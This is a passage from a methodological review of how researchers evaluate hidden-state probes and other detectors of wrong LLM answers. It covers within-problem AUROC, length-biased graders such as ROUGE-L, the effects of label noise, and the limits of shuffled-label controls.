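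Difficulty can't explain that result, but where each answer states its conclusion, which is visible in the text, largely can. In 78% of all the pairs, including those used for training, the wrong answer stated its conclusion earlier than the correct one. The probe was right on 76% of these pairs and on only 52% of the rest. Ranking by the position of the conclusion alone gave 0.781, better than the probe's 0.709 on the same pairs, although that position isn't available at token 48 because the conclusion comes later. A simple classifier that counted words and character sequences in the first 48 tokens reached 0.759. So the attempt does contain early evidence of failure, and on these questions it can be found from the text as well as with a probe.

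Kirin could not establish the effect elsewhere. The probe was right on 53% of 253 pairs on GSM8K, and on 57% of 102 pairs with another model from the same family. Both intervals include chance and effects large enough to be useful.

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the largest within-question comparison in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, a paper on training models to state better-calibrated confidence. They sampled ten answers to each of 1,000 questions from four factual datasets and trained a probe on TriviaQA, using the hidden state just before the final answer. They compared the probe with answer frequency, the share of the ten samples that gave the same answer.

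| Model and dataset | Mixed questions | Probe, pooled | Probe, within | Answer frequency, within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | 266 | 0.948 | 0.743 | 0.706 |
| Qwen3-14B, EntityQuestions | 234 | 0.913 | 0.700 | 0.683 |
| Qwen3-14B, NQ-open | 361 | 0.826 | 0.587 | 0.610 |
| Qwen3-14B, SimpleQA | 158 | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.512 |
| Ministral-3-8B, TriviaQA | 302 | 0.919 | 0.723 | 0.773 |
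| Ministral-3-8B, EntityQuestions | 175 | 0.902 | 0.672 | 0.704 |
| Ministral-3-8B, NQ-open | 362 | 0.816 | 0.587 | 0.630 |
| Ministral-3-8B, SimpleQA | 173 | 0.628 | 0.555 | 0.533 |

"Mixed" questions are those with at least one correct and one wrong answer. The probe beats chance on every dataset, and with around a thousand mixed questions per model, this is unlikely to be luck. But its performance drops by 0.07 to 0.24 when difficulty no longer helps, and answer frequency does about as well. This explains why, in the same study, picking the sample with the best probe score was barely more accurate than taking the most common answer.

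Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that models detect their own reasoning errors while expressing confidence in them. Their probe on Qwen2.5-3B reached 0.95 on competition mathematics. To control for difficulty, they generated five traces for each of 50 problems and compared the probe's error scores for correct and wrong traces. The table reports the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between the two average scores in standard deviations. The last column gives the approximate AUROC if scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

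| Model | Mixed problems | Cohen's d | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14 | −0.30 | 0.42 |

Yuan and colleagues summarize the effect as 0.55 to 0.83, but this range leaves out the 14-billion-parameter model and includes a value that isn't in their table. The effect was reversed for the only reasoning model, though with 14 problems that could easily be noise. The conversion is rough, but it puts even the better results near those of Xi and colleagues and far below 0.95. Problem difficulty may also still affect these results. A problem with four wrong traces and one correct one counts mostly toward the "wrong" average, so unless Yuan and colleagues averaged within each problem first, harder problems would still raise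 the wrong group's score.

They ran no length baseline. Their only check on length was a significance test of the difference in average token count between correct and wrong outputs of Qwen2.5-3B, which gave p = 0.211. That test doesn't measure how well length ranks the traces, and it doesn't compare pairs from one problem. Their text classifier, which scored 0.59, used only the first reasoning step, where the probe scored 0.79. They report no comparable text classifier for the 0.95, which came from the last token of the whole trace. Their settings list a limit of 512 new tokens for reasoning, so some wrong traces could have stopped mid-sentence instead of ending with the requested answer line, and a probe on the last token would very easily detect that.

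Length is a less likely explanation for some results on code. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which repeatedly revise a partly masked text. Probes ranked passing programs above failing ones for the same task with best-layer AUROCs of about 0.68 to 0.82 across six models. The probe still scored 0.670 on 392 programs that differed only by small edits, such as replacing "<" with "<=", which leave length almost unchanged. Simpler signals again did about as well as the probes or better. For DiffuCoder-7B, the probe reached 0.842 and the model's token entropy 0.838. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes one token at a time, the probe reached 0.677 and the program's log-probability 0.703. Miglani and colleagues chose the best layer on the same data they reported, which slightly favors the probes.

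These studies are good evidence that hidden states contain some information about the individual attempt. Probes commonly score 0.6 to 0.75 within a problem when applied to a finished or nearly finished answer. Bulut's null result concerns the first few hundred tokens. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in token probabilities, which were near chance within a question for short prefixes and became more predictive toward the end. The studies don't show that a probe is needed to get this information. Wherever researchers tried a good alternative within problems, whether answer frequency, token probabilities or a classifier on the text, it came close to the probe or beat it.

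### Designing a within-problem test

Whether to run this test depends on what the detector is for. For medical risk models tested in several hospitals, van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, recommend the within-hospital score when doctors will use the model to decide who gets treated at their own hospital. By the same reasoning, a detector that chooses among several answers to one question needs a good within-problem score, because it can't choose between answers it rates equally. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) introduced a measure for this purpose, the share of same-question pairs in which the correct response has the higher confidence. A detector that decides which questions need more work can do well by measuring difficulty alone. Zhou and colleagues used token certainty early in each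 response to decide how many responses to sample, and certainty near the end to weight the votes. This cut the tokens generated by 82% compared with always sampling 256 responses, and accuracy rose slightly, from 78.7% to 79.5%.

The test needs several attempts per problem, sampled with some randomness, since a model that always picks the likeliest token gives the same answer each time. Only mixed problems contribute pairs. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that n attempts include both outcomes is

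1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, four attempts have a 34% chance of producing a mix of correct and incorrect answers, and ten attempts have a 65% chance. Comparing answers within one problem therefore requires many attempts or many problems when the model is accurate. Kirin's 1,164 questions, with four answers each, yielded only 130 mixed questions with usable answers.

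All attempts at a problem should be on the same side of the train-test split. The researcher then computes an AUROC for each mixed problem in the test data and averages them. Subtracting each problem's average from its hidden states matters for a linear probe only in training. At test time, it shifts all scores for a problem by the same amount, which leaves that problem's AUROC unchanged.

A study needs to state the weights in its average, because they can change the result. Equal weights let a problem with a single wrong attempt count as much as one with fifty. Weighting by the number of pairs gives more influence to problems with a balanced mix of outcomes. For the same certainty score, Zhou and colleagues got 0.615 with equal weights and 0.583 with pair weights. In van Klaveren and colleagues' study of 2,081 brain-injury patients at 35 hospitals, the within-hospital score was 0.75 with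 equal weights and 0.84 when more precise estimates got more weight. Bulut's two weightings gave 0.496 and 0.515 at four tokens, so the conclusion there doesn't depend on the choice.

Intervals should come from resampling problems, not attempts or pairs. If a problem has one wrong attempt and nine correct ones, its nine pairs all depend on that one wrong attempt, and treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow. In each round of the bootstrap, the researcher draws as many problems as there are in the test set, with replacement, and recomputes the average, counting each problem as many times as it was drawn. Miglani and colleagues acknowledge that their code merged repeated draws, which makes the interval unreliable, and they rely on point estimates instead.

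This test should also include the surface baselines. Holding the problem fixed removes differences in difficulty, template and question length, but attempts still differ in length, wording and whether they hit the token limit. Longer traces are usually more likely to be wrong, but in two of Bulut's problems the failures were the short ones, and in Kirin's logic task the wrong answers tended to state their conclusion first. A length baseline that scores longer traces as riskier would fall below 0.5 on Bulut's two problems, while a probe could benefit from the same length cue.

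### Problems that the test leaves out

Restricting the data to mixed problems removes every problem that the model always solves or always fails. This narrows the range of difficulty, which also changes scores that compare different questions. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the 865 mixed cases out of 1,290 combinations of model and question, their certainty score's performance at ranking questions by success rate fell from 0.740 to 0.666. Which problems are mixed also depends on the model, so two models' within-problem scores usually come from different sets of questions.

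More seriously, the excluded problems can contain most of the errors. In Xi and colleagues' data, Qwen3-14B answered 6.6% of its SimpleQA attempts correctly, and 158 of the 1,000 questions were mixed. A mixed question has at most nine wrong answers out of ten, so the mixed questions account for at most 1,422 of roughly 9,340 wrong answers. At least 84% of the errors therefore came from questions that the model got wrong every time, and the within-question score of 0.561 excludes them.

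Agreement between samples can't reveal errors that a model repeats on every attempt, so a detector that caught them would be especially valuable. In Kirin, the early probe still separated correct from wrong logic answers with an AUROC of 0.69 when all the usable samples for a question agreed. Only 36 of those 1,855 answers were wrong, and each comparison was between different questions, so difficulty may account for the result. A detector of repeated errors can only be tested across questions, and the baseline must include the best available measures of difficulty.

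## Correctness labels that share the detector's bias

An AUROC measures how well a detector predicts the correctness labels, and some of those labels are wrong. On large test sets, the labels usually come from an automatic grader, a program that compares each answer with a reference answer. If the grader tends to mark correct answers wrong when they are long, and the detector scores long answers as risky, the detector's AUROC is inflated because it predicts the grader's mistakes. Adding a length baseline doesn't fix this, because the baseline's AUROC is inflated in the same way.

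### How a grader can penalize length

ROUGE-L, a popular grader, finds the longest series of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, ignoring gaps. Dividing its length by the number of words in the answer gives precision, and dividing by the number in the reference gives recall. The grader combines the two into an F1 score (their harmonic mean) and accepts the answer if the score reaches a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5. If the reference is a single word and an answer of n words contains it, then

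F1 = 2 / (n + 1).

With an F1 threshold of 0.3 and a one-word reference answer, every correct answer of six or more words fails. *The Illusion of Progress* gives the example of a model that was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. Its twelve-word reply contained the reference answer, 1813, but had an F1 of only 0.15. The wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and passes.

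### Independent and shared mistakes

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out what such mistakes do to AUROC. Let h be the true label of an answer (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), ĥ the grader's label, and g the detector's error score. The true and measured AUROCs are

A = P(gᵢ < gⱼ | hᵢ = 1, hⱼ = 0) and Â = P(gᵢ < gⱼ | ĥᵢ = 1, ĥⱼ = 0).

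Let α be the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and β the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. Suppose first that, within the truly correct answers and within the truly wrong ones, the grader's mistakes are independent of the detector's score. In a pair with one answer marked correct and one marked wrong, each label may be right or wrong, which gives four cases.

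| Truth about the pair | Share of pairs | Average credit |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels are right | αβ | A |
| Both labels are wrong | (1 − α)(1 − β) | 1 − A |
| Both answers are correct | α(1 − β) | ½ |
| Both answers are wrong | (1 − α)β | ½ |

Adding up the credit and simplifying gives

Â − ½ = (α + β − 1) × (A − ½).

Every detector's distance from chance shrinks by the same factor. The scores are too low, but with enough data the ranking of detectors stays the same if α + β > 1.

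*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler version, Â = A(1 − 2p) + p, which assumes that each label flips with probability p and that there are equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. With 10% of labels flipped, a true AUROC of 0.85 is measured as 0.78. If only one answer in ten is wrong, the same noise lowers the measured AUROC further, to 0.67 by the general formula, because half of the answers marked wrong are actually correct.

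Mistakes that the grader and detector share can raise the detector's measured AUROC. If the grader rejects some correct answers for being long, then when one of two correct answers is marked wrong, it is usually the longer one. A detector that treats longer answers as riskier therefore averages more than half credit on these pairs, even though both answers are correct. The gain varies between detectors, so their ranking can change. Santilli and colleagues conclude that the measured AUROC then exceeds the true one, but this holds only if the gain outweighs the pull toward 0.5 that label errors also cause.

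Suppose a test set has 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, and half of each group are long. The grader marks 40 of the 50 long correct answers as wrong and makes no other mistakes. It therefore marks 60 answers as correct, 10 of them long, and 140 as wrong, 90 of them long. We can now compare length with a detector that uses real evidence of error unrelated to length.

| Detector | AUROC, true labels | AUROC, grader's labels |
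|---|---|---|
| Length (long or short) | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Real evidence | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The useless detector now beats the good one.

### Seven graders compared

To see whether this happens in practice, Santilli and colleagues scored eight detection methods with seven graders, on four question sets and four models of about 7 billion parameters. Some graders counted shared words, some compared embeddings, and some used a language model as a judge. The prompt-based judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was given the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and judged whether the two answers meant the same.

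The ranking of the methods depended on the grader. Token and character counts were competitive under most graders based on word overlap or embeddings, but came last under the language-model judges.

To find out which graders to trust, the researchers collected four human ratings for each of 450 answers by Qwen2.5-7B. The prompted judge and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check factual consistency, agreed most with the human ratings. ROUGE-L recall came next. It does not factor in answer length, but a model can raise its score by listing several candidate answers. These three graders also ranked the detection methods fairly consistently.

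Much of the trouble with the other graders came from the threshold. The best value varied between question sets and depended on how wordy the answers were, so a threshold copied from an earlier paper could mark nearly everything wrong. Some common software is biased against short answers instead. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that a widely used implementation of two other overlap measures returns zero for any answer shorter than two words (ROUGE-2) or four words (BLEU), so a correct one-word answer always fails.

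The human ratings support the language-model judges, but they cover answers from only one model, which belongs to the same family as the prompted judge. The raters also compared each answer with the reference and were told not to use their own knowledge, so mistakes in the references carry over into the ratings.

### The Illusion of Progress

*The Illusion of Progress* compared ROUGE-L, with a threshold of 0.3, against GPT-4o-mini as a judge. Three people rated each of 200 Mistral-7B answers, chosen to include many disagreements between the two graders. The published figures fit a sample of 70 wrong and 130 correct answers. ROUGE-L flagged 67 of the wrong answers but also 100 of the correct ones, for a precision of 0.401. The judge also flagged 67 wrong answers but only 24 correct ones, for a precision of 0.736. Both graders probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary data, but ROUGE-L was far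 worse at identifying correct answers.

The abstract reports that detectors' scores fall by up to 45.9% when the judge replaces ROUGE. That figure is for perplexity, a detector based on the average surprise per token, whose score fell from 0.852 to 0.584 for Mistral on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries. The 45.9% is the drop divided by the lower score. As a share of the original score, the drop is about 31%.

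Even the 0.852 is doubtful. For Mistral, perplexity tended to be lower on longer answers, while ROUGE tended to mark longer answers wrong. Answers marked correct should therefore have had higher perplexity, giving an AUROC below 0.5. None of the 216 AUROCs in the two main tables is below 0.5, which suggests that the direction of each score was chosen after seeing the labels. The drop was also not universal, since three of the six detectors tested on Llama-3.1-8B without examples in the prompt scored slightly higher on average under the judge.

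The results for length are more convincing. The table shows averages over NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD, with and without five examples of short answers in the prompt.

| Model and prompt | Length, ROUGE | Length, judge | Semantic entropy, ROUGE | Semantic entropy, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no examples | 0.908 | 0.644 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Llama, no examples | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.751 | 0.760 |
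| Mistral, five examples | 0.865 | 0.693 | 0.750 | 0.732 |
| Llama, five examples | 0.692 | 0.671 | 0.742 | 0.773 |

Length beats semantic entropy in three of the four rows under ROUGE and in none under the judge. Random grading mistakes can't explain this difference. On NQ-Open without examples, the judge marked 39.0% of Mistral's answers correct and ROUGE only 7.8%, so at least a third of the answers that ROUGE marked wrong were correct by the judge's standard. Length scored 0.634 under the judge. If ROUGE's extra mistakes had been independent of length, then by the formula above length could have scored at most 0.59 under ROUGE, but it scored 0.934.

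Several detectors also correlated strongly with length. The correlation for Eigenscore, which measures how widely the hidden states of several sampled answers spread out, was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. For eRank, which estimates how many dimensions an answer's hidden states fill, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.80, and for semantic entropy they were 0.44 and 0.63. These figures don't prove that the detectors measure only length, because wrong answers were longer on average even by the judge's labels, so any good detector would correlate with length to some extent.

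The paper's claim that length can match or exceed semantic entropy needs qualifying. Its stronger length baselines take the mean or standard deviation of the lengths of ten sampled answers per question. With examples in the prompt, the best of these came within about 0.02 of semantic entropy on average for both models. Without examples, it trailed by 0.07 to 0.08. A length baseline clearly beat semantic entropy in only one of the twelve combinations of model, prompt and dataset. Length also beat several other detectors, including Eigenscore for Mistral when the prompt contained examples.

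A last experiment repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds words but no information. On NQ-Open the AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four, with smaller gains on the other two datasets. Repetition can change the labels because F1 penalizes extra words. A correct three-word answer to a question with a one-word reference scores 0.5 and passes, but repeating it once lowers the score to 0.29 and it fails. The gains show that the evaluation is measuring something other than factual accuracy, but their size is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't name the detector or give the corresponding scores with the judge's labels.

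### Why length came last in only one study

When a language model judged correctness, length came last in Santilli and colleagues' ranking but stayed competitive in *The Illusion of Progress*. The results differ partly because the studies measured length differently. Santilli and colleagues used the length of a single answer. In *The Illusion of Progress*, that measure ranked between fourth and eighth out of nine under the judge, and the best results came from the lengths of ten samples. *The Illusion of Progress* also compared length with weaker methods. It included LogDet, a hidden-state score that was barely above chance without examples in the prompt, and left out trained probes, which Santilli and colleagues included.

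The prompts probably matter too. Santilli and colleagues asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", which leaves little room for length to vary. *The Illusion of Progress* asked for an answer as brief as possible, so a model could give just a name when it knew the answer and a longer explanation when it didn't. Refusals could add to the difference, because a sentence declining to answer is longer than a one-word answer but not necessarily longer than a full sentence. Llama refused 692 of 3,610 NQ-Open questions when the prompt contained examples, and answers the judge labeled as refusals counted as wrong.

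The two studies also used different questions. Santilli and colleagues included SimpleQA, which small models mostly get wrong, and gave the models the source passage for SQuAD, while the other study left it out.

Both studies tested the same version of Mistral on TriviaQA and NQ-Open. Neither ran it with both prompts and one judge, though doing so would isolate the effect of the prompt with little extra work.

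Ielanskyi and colleagues ranked fourteen methods and found answer length among the top three in 31% of their question-answering tests when they averaged over several judges, compared with 21% expected from random ranking. When they picked the grader that most favored length, the figure rose to 56%. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) examined length in the only one of its datasets where response length varied widely. For one model, the share of responses with hallucinations rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Length is therefore worth testing even with a good judge, particularly when the prompt lets answers vary in length.

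### Mistakes by judges and answer checkers

A language-model judge removes most of the length bias in these studies, but it can have other biases that a detector shares. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) found that GPT-5-mini agreed with human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 answers to TruthfulQA questions. The judge accepted under 1% of the wrong answers but rejected 8.5% of the correct ones, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. A detector that counts hedging words would be marked right for flagging the hedged ones.

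A trained probe is especially vulnerable to this bias because the grader supplies both its training and test labels. If the grader marks hedged answers as incorrect, the probe can learn to detect hedging, and it will score well on the test for doing so.

A detector's score also varies randomly with the judge. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that with a single judge, a detector's AUROC could have a standard deviation of up to 0.04 depending on the model, prompt and sampling. Semantic entropy's lead of 0.02 over the best length baseline is well within that range. Averaging the AUROC over four judges roughly halved the variation, and using more than ten added little benefit. All the judging in the study cost about $40.

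In mathematics, rule-based checkers are more common than language-model judges, and they mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested such checkers on four datasets. Two of the checkers accepted no wrong answers but rejected between 5% and 22% of the correct ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes an exact-match rule that rejected 0.028672 because the reference was written as the equal fraction 448/15625. A language-model judge can make more errors of both kinds. On 500 competition problems, one such judge wrongly rejected 81 answers and wrongly accepted 168, while a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 and wrongly accepted none.

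When most answers are correct, a checker that wrongly rejects even a modest share of them can put many correct answers in the "wrong" group. In *TinyV* (2025), two language models rechecked 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, and both judged 38.5% of them correct. That makes β, the share of rejected answers that are actually wrong, about 0.62. If the mistakes were independent of a detector's score and the checker accepted no wrong answers, a true AUROC of 0.85 would be measured as 0.72.

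Checkers' mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors by answer checkers, reports that these mistakes cluster by problem, with a correlation of 0.53 among eight attempts at the same problem. Shared difficulty may explain part of this. But if a checker can't handle the form of a particular problem's answer, a question-only baseline can learn to predict the rejections.

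### Unreadable answers and lucky guesses

Althoubi graded answers by exact match and argues that this protects his length results from shared bias, since comparing two numbers or option letters doesn't depend on length. He concedes an exception for multiple-choice questions, where Gemma-3-12B sometimes gave a computed value instead of an option letter and the grader counted these unreadable responses as wrong. On MMLU-Pro, they made up 5% of its responses and about 16% of its errors. They were longer than the rest, with a correlation of 0.475 between length and being unreadable, so they raised the score for length as an error detector.

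Althoubi holds that this can't affect his open-ended mathematics results. He is right about option letters, but truncated traces cause a similar problem in mathematics. Marking them wrong is reasonable when the claim is about whether users get the answer they need. But a missing answer is little evidence about whether a model registers its own reasoning errors, because the model may have been reasoning correctly when the trace was cut off.

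Lucky guesses are the reverse problem, since the label is "correct" although the model didn't know the answer. Althoubi's guessing ceiling, explained with the results on reasoning length, is a special case of the formula for independent mistakes. If L is the share of correct answers that were lucky guesses, setting A = 1, α = 1 − L and β = 1 gives

ceiling = 1 − L/2.

With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B answered 62.9% of the readable four-option GPQA-Diamond responses correctly. By the earlier formula for K, 50.5% of responses were correct through knowledge and the remaining 12.4% were lucky guesses. The share of correct answers that were lucky, L, is therefore 0.124/0.629 = 0.197, which puts the ceiling at 0.90. Agreement among the model's eight samples scored only 0.742, so guessing explains less than half of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1. For Gemma-3-12B, agreement scored 0.605 against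 a much lower ceiling of 0.735.

The ceiling is an estimate, not a strict limit. Althoubi points out that partial knowledge would lower it, because a model that narrows every question to two options and picks one at random doesn't fully know any of the answers. But confident misconceptions would raise it. A model that firmly believes a wrong answer isn't guessing on that question, so more of its correct answers must come from knowledge than the formula assumes. In all sixteen of Althoubi's tests, agreement was at least 0.094 below the ceiling.

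### Checks to run on a grader

These checks need some human ratings but no new detector, and most are inexpensive.

1. Have people rate about 100 answers that the grader marked correct and 100 that it marked wrong, drawn at random from the data used to test the detector. The shares they confirm estimate α and β. If 10 of 100 labels turn out to be wrong, the 95% interval for the error rate is still roughly 5% to 18%. Ratings from another task are a poor substitute. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), a Gemini judge matched human labels on all 200 synthetic examples but on only 83.3% of natural ones.

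2. Among the answers that people rated correct, measure how well length predicts which ones the grader marked wrong, then do the same with the detector's score. Repeat both tests among the answers people rated wrong. AUROCs clearly away from 0.5 are a sign of shared bias. If the mistakes appear independent, an estimate of the true AUROC is ½ + (Â − ½)/(α + β − 1).

3. Change the form of correct answers without changing their content. Put a one-word answer in a full sentence, repeat it, add a hedge, or turn a fraction into a decimal. The label should stay the same.

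4. Score all detectors again with a grader of a different kind, or average their AUROCs over about four judges from different model families, and report any change in the ranking. The comparison in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* stayed stable when the judge changed.

5. Treat refusals and unreadable answers like truncated traces, and report the AUROC with and without them. On multiple-choice questions, report the guessing ceiling as well.

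6. Test a probe on labels from a different grader than the one that supplied its training labels, and on the human-rated sample. A large drop suggests that the probe learned the first grader's habits.

7. Check a sample of the reference answers against an outside source, particularly where several judges reject an answer that the model gives consistently. *Checking the Checkers* cites a sample of database-query tasks in which 62% had annotation errors. Comparing more graders against the same faulty references won't reveal such errors.

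## What shuffled labels reveal and what they miss

Many probing studies include a shuffled-label control, in which the researcher replaces the real labels with random ones and runs the test again. If the detector still scores well, the high score comes from a flaw in the procedure. If the score falls to 0.5, the original score could still have come from surface features, because the usual shuffle also breaks every link between those features and the labels. The fall therefore doesn't establish that the detector had found a real sign of error, though researchers often conclude that it does.

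### The global shuffle, step by step

1. Run the whole procedure on the real labels and record the detector's score.
2. Randomly reassign the labels across the dataset, keeping the same number of wrong answers.
3. Repeat everything that used the labels, including the choice of layer, the tuning and the training.
4. Score the new detector on held-out examples, using the shuffled labels.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 m times, and count the number k of shuffled runs that score at least as high as the real one.
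6. Compute p = (k + 1)/(m + 1).

An untrained detector, such as a token-probability score, only has to be rescored against the shuffled labels. Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, describe label shuffling as a test of whether a classifier has found real class structure in the data.

The added 1 in (k + 1)/(m + 1) counts the real labels as one of the possible arrangements. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that using k/m instead produces too many false positives. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, a worthless detector passes under k/m when k is 0 or 1, which happens 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time. Under (k + 1)/(m + 1), it passes only when k is 0, or 4.8% of the time. According to *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014), (k + 1)/(m + 1) is exact when the shuffles all differ from one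 another and from the real labels. If the researcher doesn't check for repeats, p comes out slightly too high, which makes false positives less likely.

With m shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1), which is 0.01 for 99 shuffles and 0.001 for 999. If a detector performs far above chance, a tiny p-value therefore mostly reflects how many shuffles the researcher ran.

### Faults that a global shuffle exposes

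The first fault is overfitting. A linear probe with more weights than training examples can usually fit any labels. For example, if two examples have hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1), the weights (s₁, s₂) give them the scores s₁ and s₂, so the probe can produce any pair of scores. The same holds for n examples in n or more dimensions, as long as no hidden state is a weighted sum of the others. Probing studies often have fewer training examples than dimensions. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe on about 200 trivia questions, using 3,584-dimensional hidden states from Qwen2.5-7B. Its AUROC was 1.000 on the training questions and 0.848 on held-out ones.

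A probe trained on random labels could also reach 1.000 on its own training data, so training scores can't distinguish it from a probe trained on the real labels. On held-out examples, it can only guess the random labels. Golland and Fischl (2003) also used held-out scores in the permutation test they proposed for medical scans, where the data have many dimensions and few examples.

Shuffled labels can also reveal how much choosing the best layer inflates a score, but only if each shuffled run repeats the search, as Kazei's did. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite 500 medical exam questions in four writing styles, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. They trained probes on four models to tell whether the supplied answer was correct. With shuffled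 labels, the average AUROC over all layers was 0.488, which is the figure in the main text. But their results with true labels come from the best layer in each condition, where the shuffled probes averaged between 0.54 and 0.58 depending on the style, and one reached 0.622. The probes trained on true labels averaged 0.775 on textbook-style questions, well above either shuffled baseline, but a result of 0.58 would have looked like a signal next to 0.488.

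Shuffling the labels can reveal leakage, which occurs when test labels influence training. Suppose a researcher has 200 answers, half of them wrong, and uses all 200 to find the single dimension of the hidden state that best predicts the label. With 4,000 independent dimensions and random labels, the best one would have an AUROC of about 0.65 by chance. Splitting the data into training and test sets afterwards doesn't help, because the test labels have already affected the choice. If the researcher shuffles the labels and repeats the selection, the AUROC will still be well above 0.5, which shows the leakage.

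Shuffling labels misses other kinds of leakage. If several rows come from the same problem and the researcher shuffles each row's label separately, those rows no longer share a label. Recognizing that they come from the same problem then doesn't help the probe in the shuffled runs, although it helped a lot in the real one.

A shuffle can also show that a finding doesn't depend on the labels. Tran froze the probe after the model's first answers and then asked the model to answer again. On answers that stayed wrong, the probe's estimate that the answer was correct rose on average in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. Tran then trained 100 probes on shuffled labels. On Qwen2.5-7B, their average rise was close to zero, compared with 0.383 for the real probe. But on three other models, 29% to 59% of the shuffled probes matched the real one (p-values of about 0.3 to 0.6), so the finding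 was much less general than the consistent rise across all 24 combinations had suggested.

### Why a detector that reads only length passes

A global shuffle tests the hypothesis that the detector's inputs have no association with the labels. Rejecting that hypothesis does not show what the association is. Suppose a token count has an AUROC of 0.72 on 1,000 answers, half of them wrong. Under a global shuffle, its AUROC averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.018, so the real score is 12 standard deviations above chance. The lookup table from the two-template example scores almost 14 standard deviations above chance, but neither result is evidence of what the model represents.

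The reasoning-type probe in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* is an extreme case. Sahoo and colleagues compared its perfect accuracy with the accuracy obtained under 5,000 label shuffles and reported p < 0.0002. The smallest possible p-value with 5,000 shuffles is 1/5,001, just under 0.0002, so no shuffle matched the probe. Each dataset supplied a single reasoning type, so a rule that predicted the type from the dataset's name would have had the same p-value.

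*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) used a global shuffle to test probes that sort the evidence given to a model into three states. Accuracy fell from 0.69–0.91 to an average of 0.332, about chance. The paper infers that the probes depend on "meaningful evidence-state labels". The shuffle shows that the probes can't score well on arbitrary labels, but a probe that recognized the three states by the length or layout of the evidence would also have fallen to about chance.

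Mishra and colleagues also conclude from their shuffled-label test that the probe detects correctness, "not spurious structure in the hidden states". But their appendix reports that Claude's correct answers tended to be somewhat longer than its wrong ones. A classifier using only word count scored between 0.60 and 0.77 on the rewritten answers, and it would have passed the same test.

Their better evidence comes from the original exam options, where word count scored 0.52 and a probe trained and tested on those options averaged 0.653. This is good evidence for some signal beyond length, though the signal is weaker than the 0.775 suggests. Length probably explains part of the difference between 0.653 and 0.775, although the rewriting changed other things too.

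They also argue that length doesn't affect any of their comparisons because they built all the inputs in the same way, but this isn't true of the comparison between exams. The probe trained on rewritten answers scored only about 0.56 on the original wording of a second exam, MedMCQA, where word count was again uninformative. After Claude rewrote 100 of those questions and their answers, the probe scored 0.727. Restoring the length cue could explain part of that increase.

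### Shuffling within groups

A within-group shuffle reassigns labels only among answers that share a surface feature. In the two-template example, template A still has 50 wrong answers out of 500 after every shuffle and template B still has 250, but the wrong labels fall on random answers within each template. A detector can no longer predict errors within a template, but template identity predicts them as well as before. The table gives the average scores for the three detectors from the section on problem difficulty, assuming that retraining adds no noise.

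| What the detector uses | Real labels | Global shuffle | Within-template shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template only | 0.738 | 0.5 | 0.738 |
| Template and some evidence from the answer | 0.779 | 0.5 | 0.738 |
| Some evidence from the answer only | 0.600 | 0.5 | 0.519 |

A detector that can recognize the template has to beat 0.738 rather than 0.5. The lookup doesn't, and the second detector does by 0.041. The third detector has the lowest score but still beats its own reference, which is only 0.519. That reference is slightly above 0.5 because answers from template B look worse on average, and this difference still helps somewhat after the shuffle. Each detector therefore needs its own shuffled runs to set its reference.

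The figure of 0.738 also depends on both templates being in the training data. If the split holds out whole templates, the reference will usually be lower.

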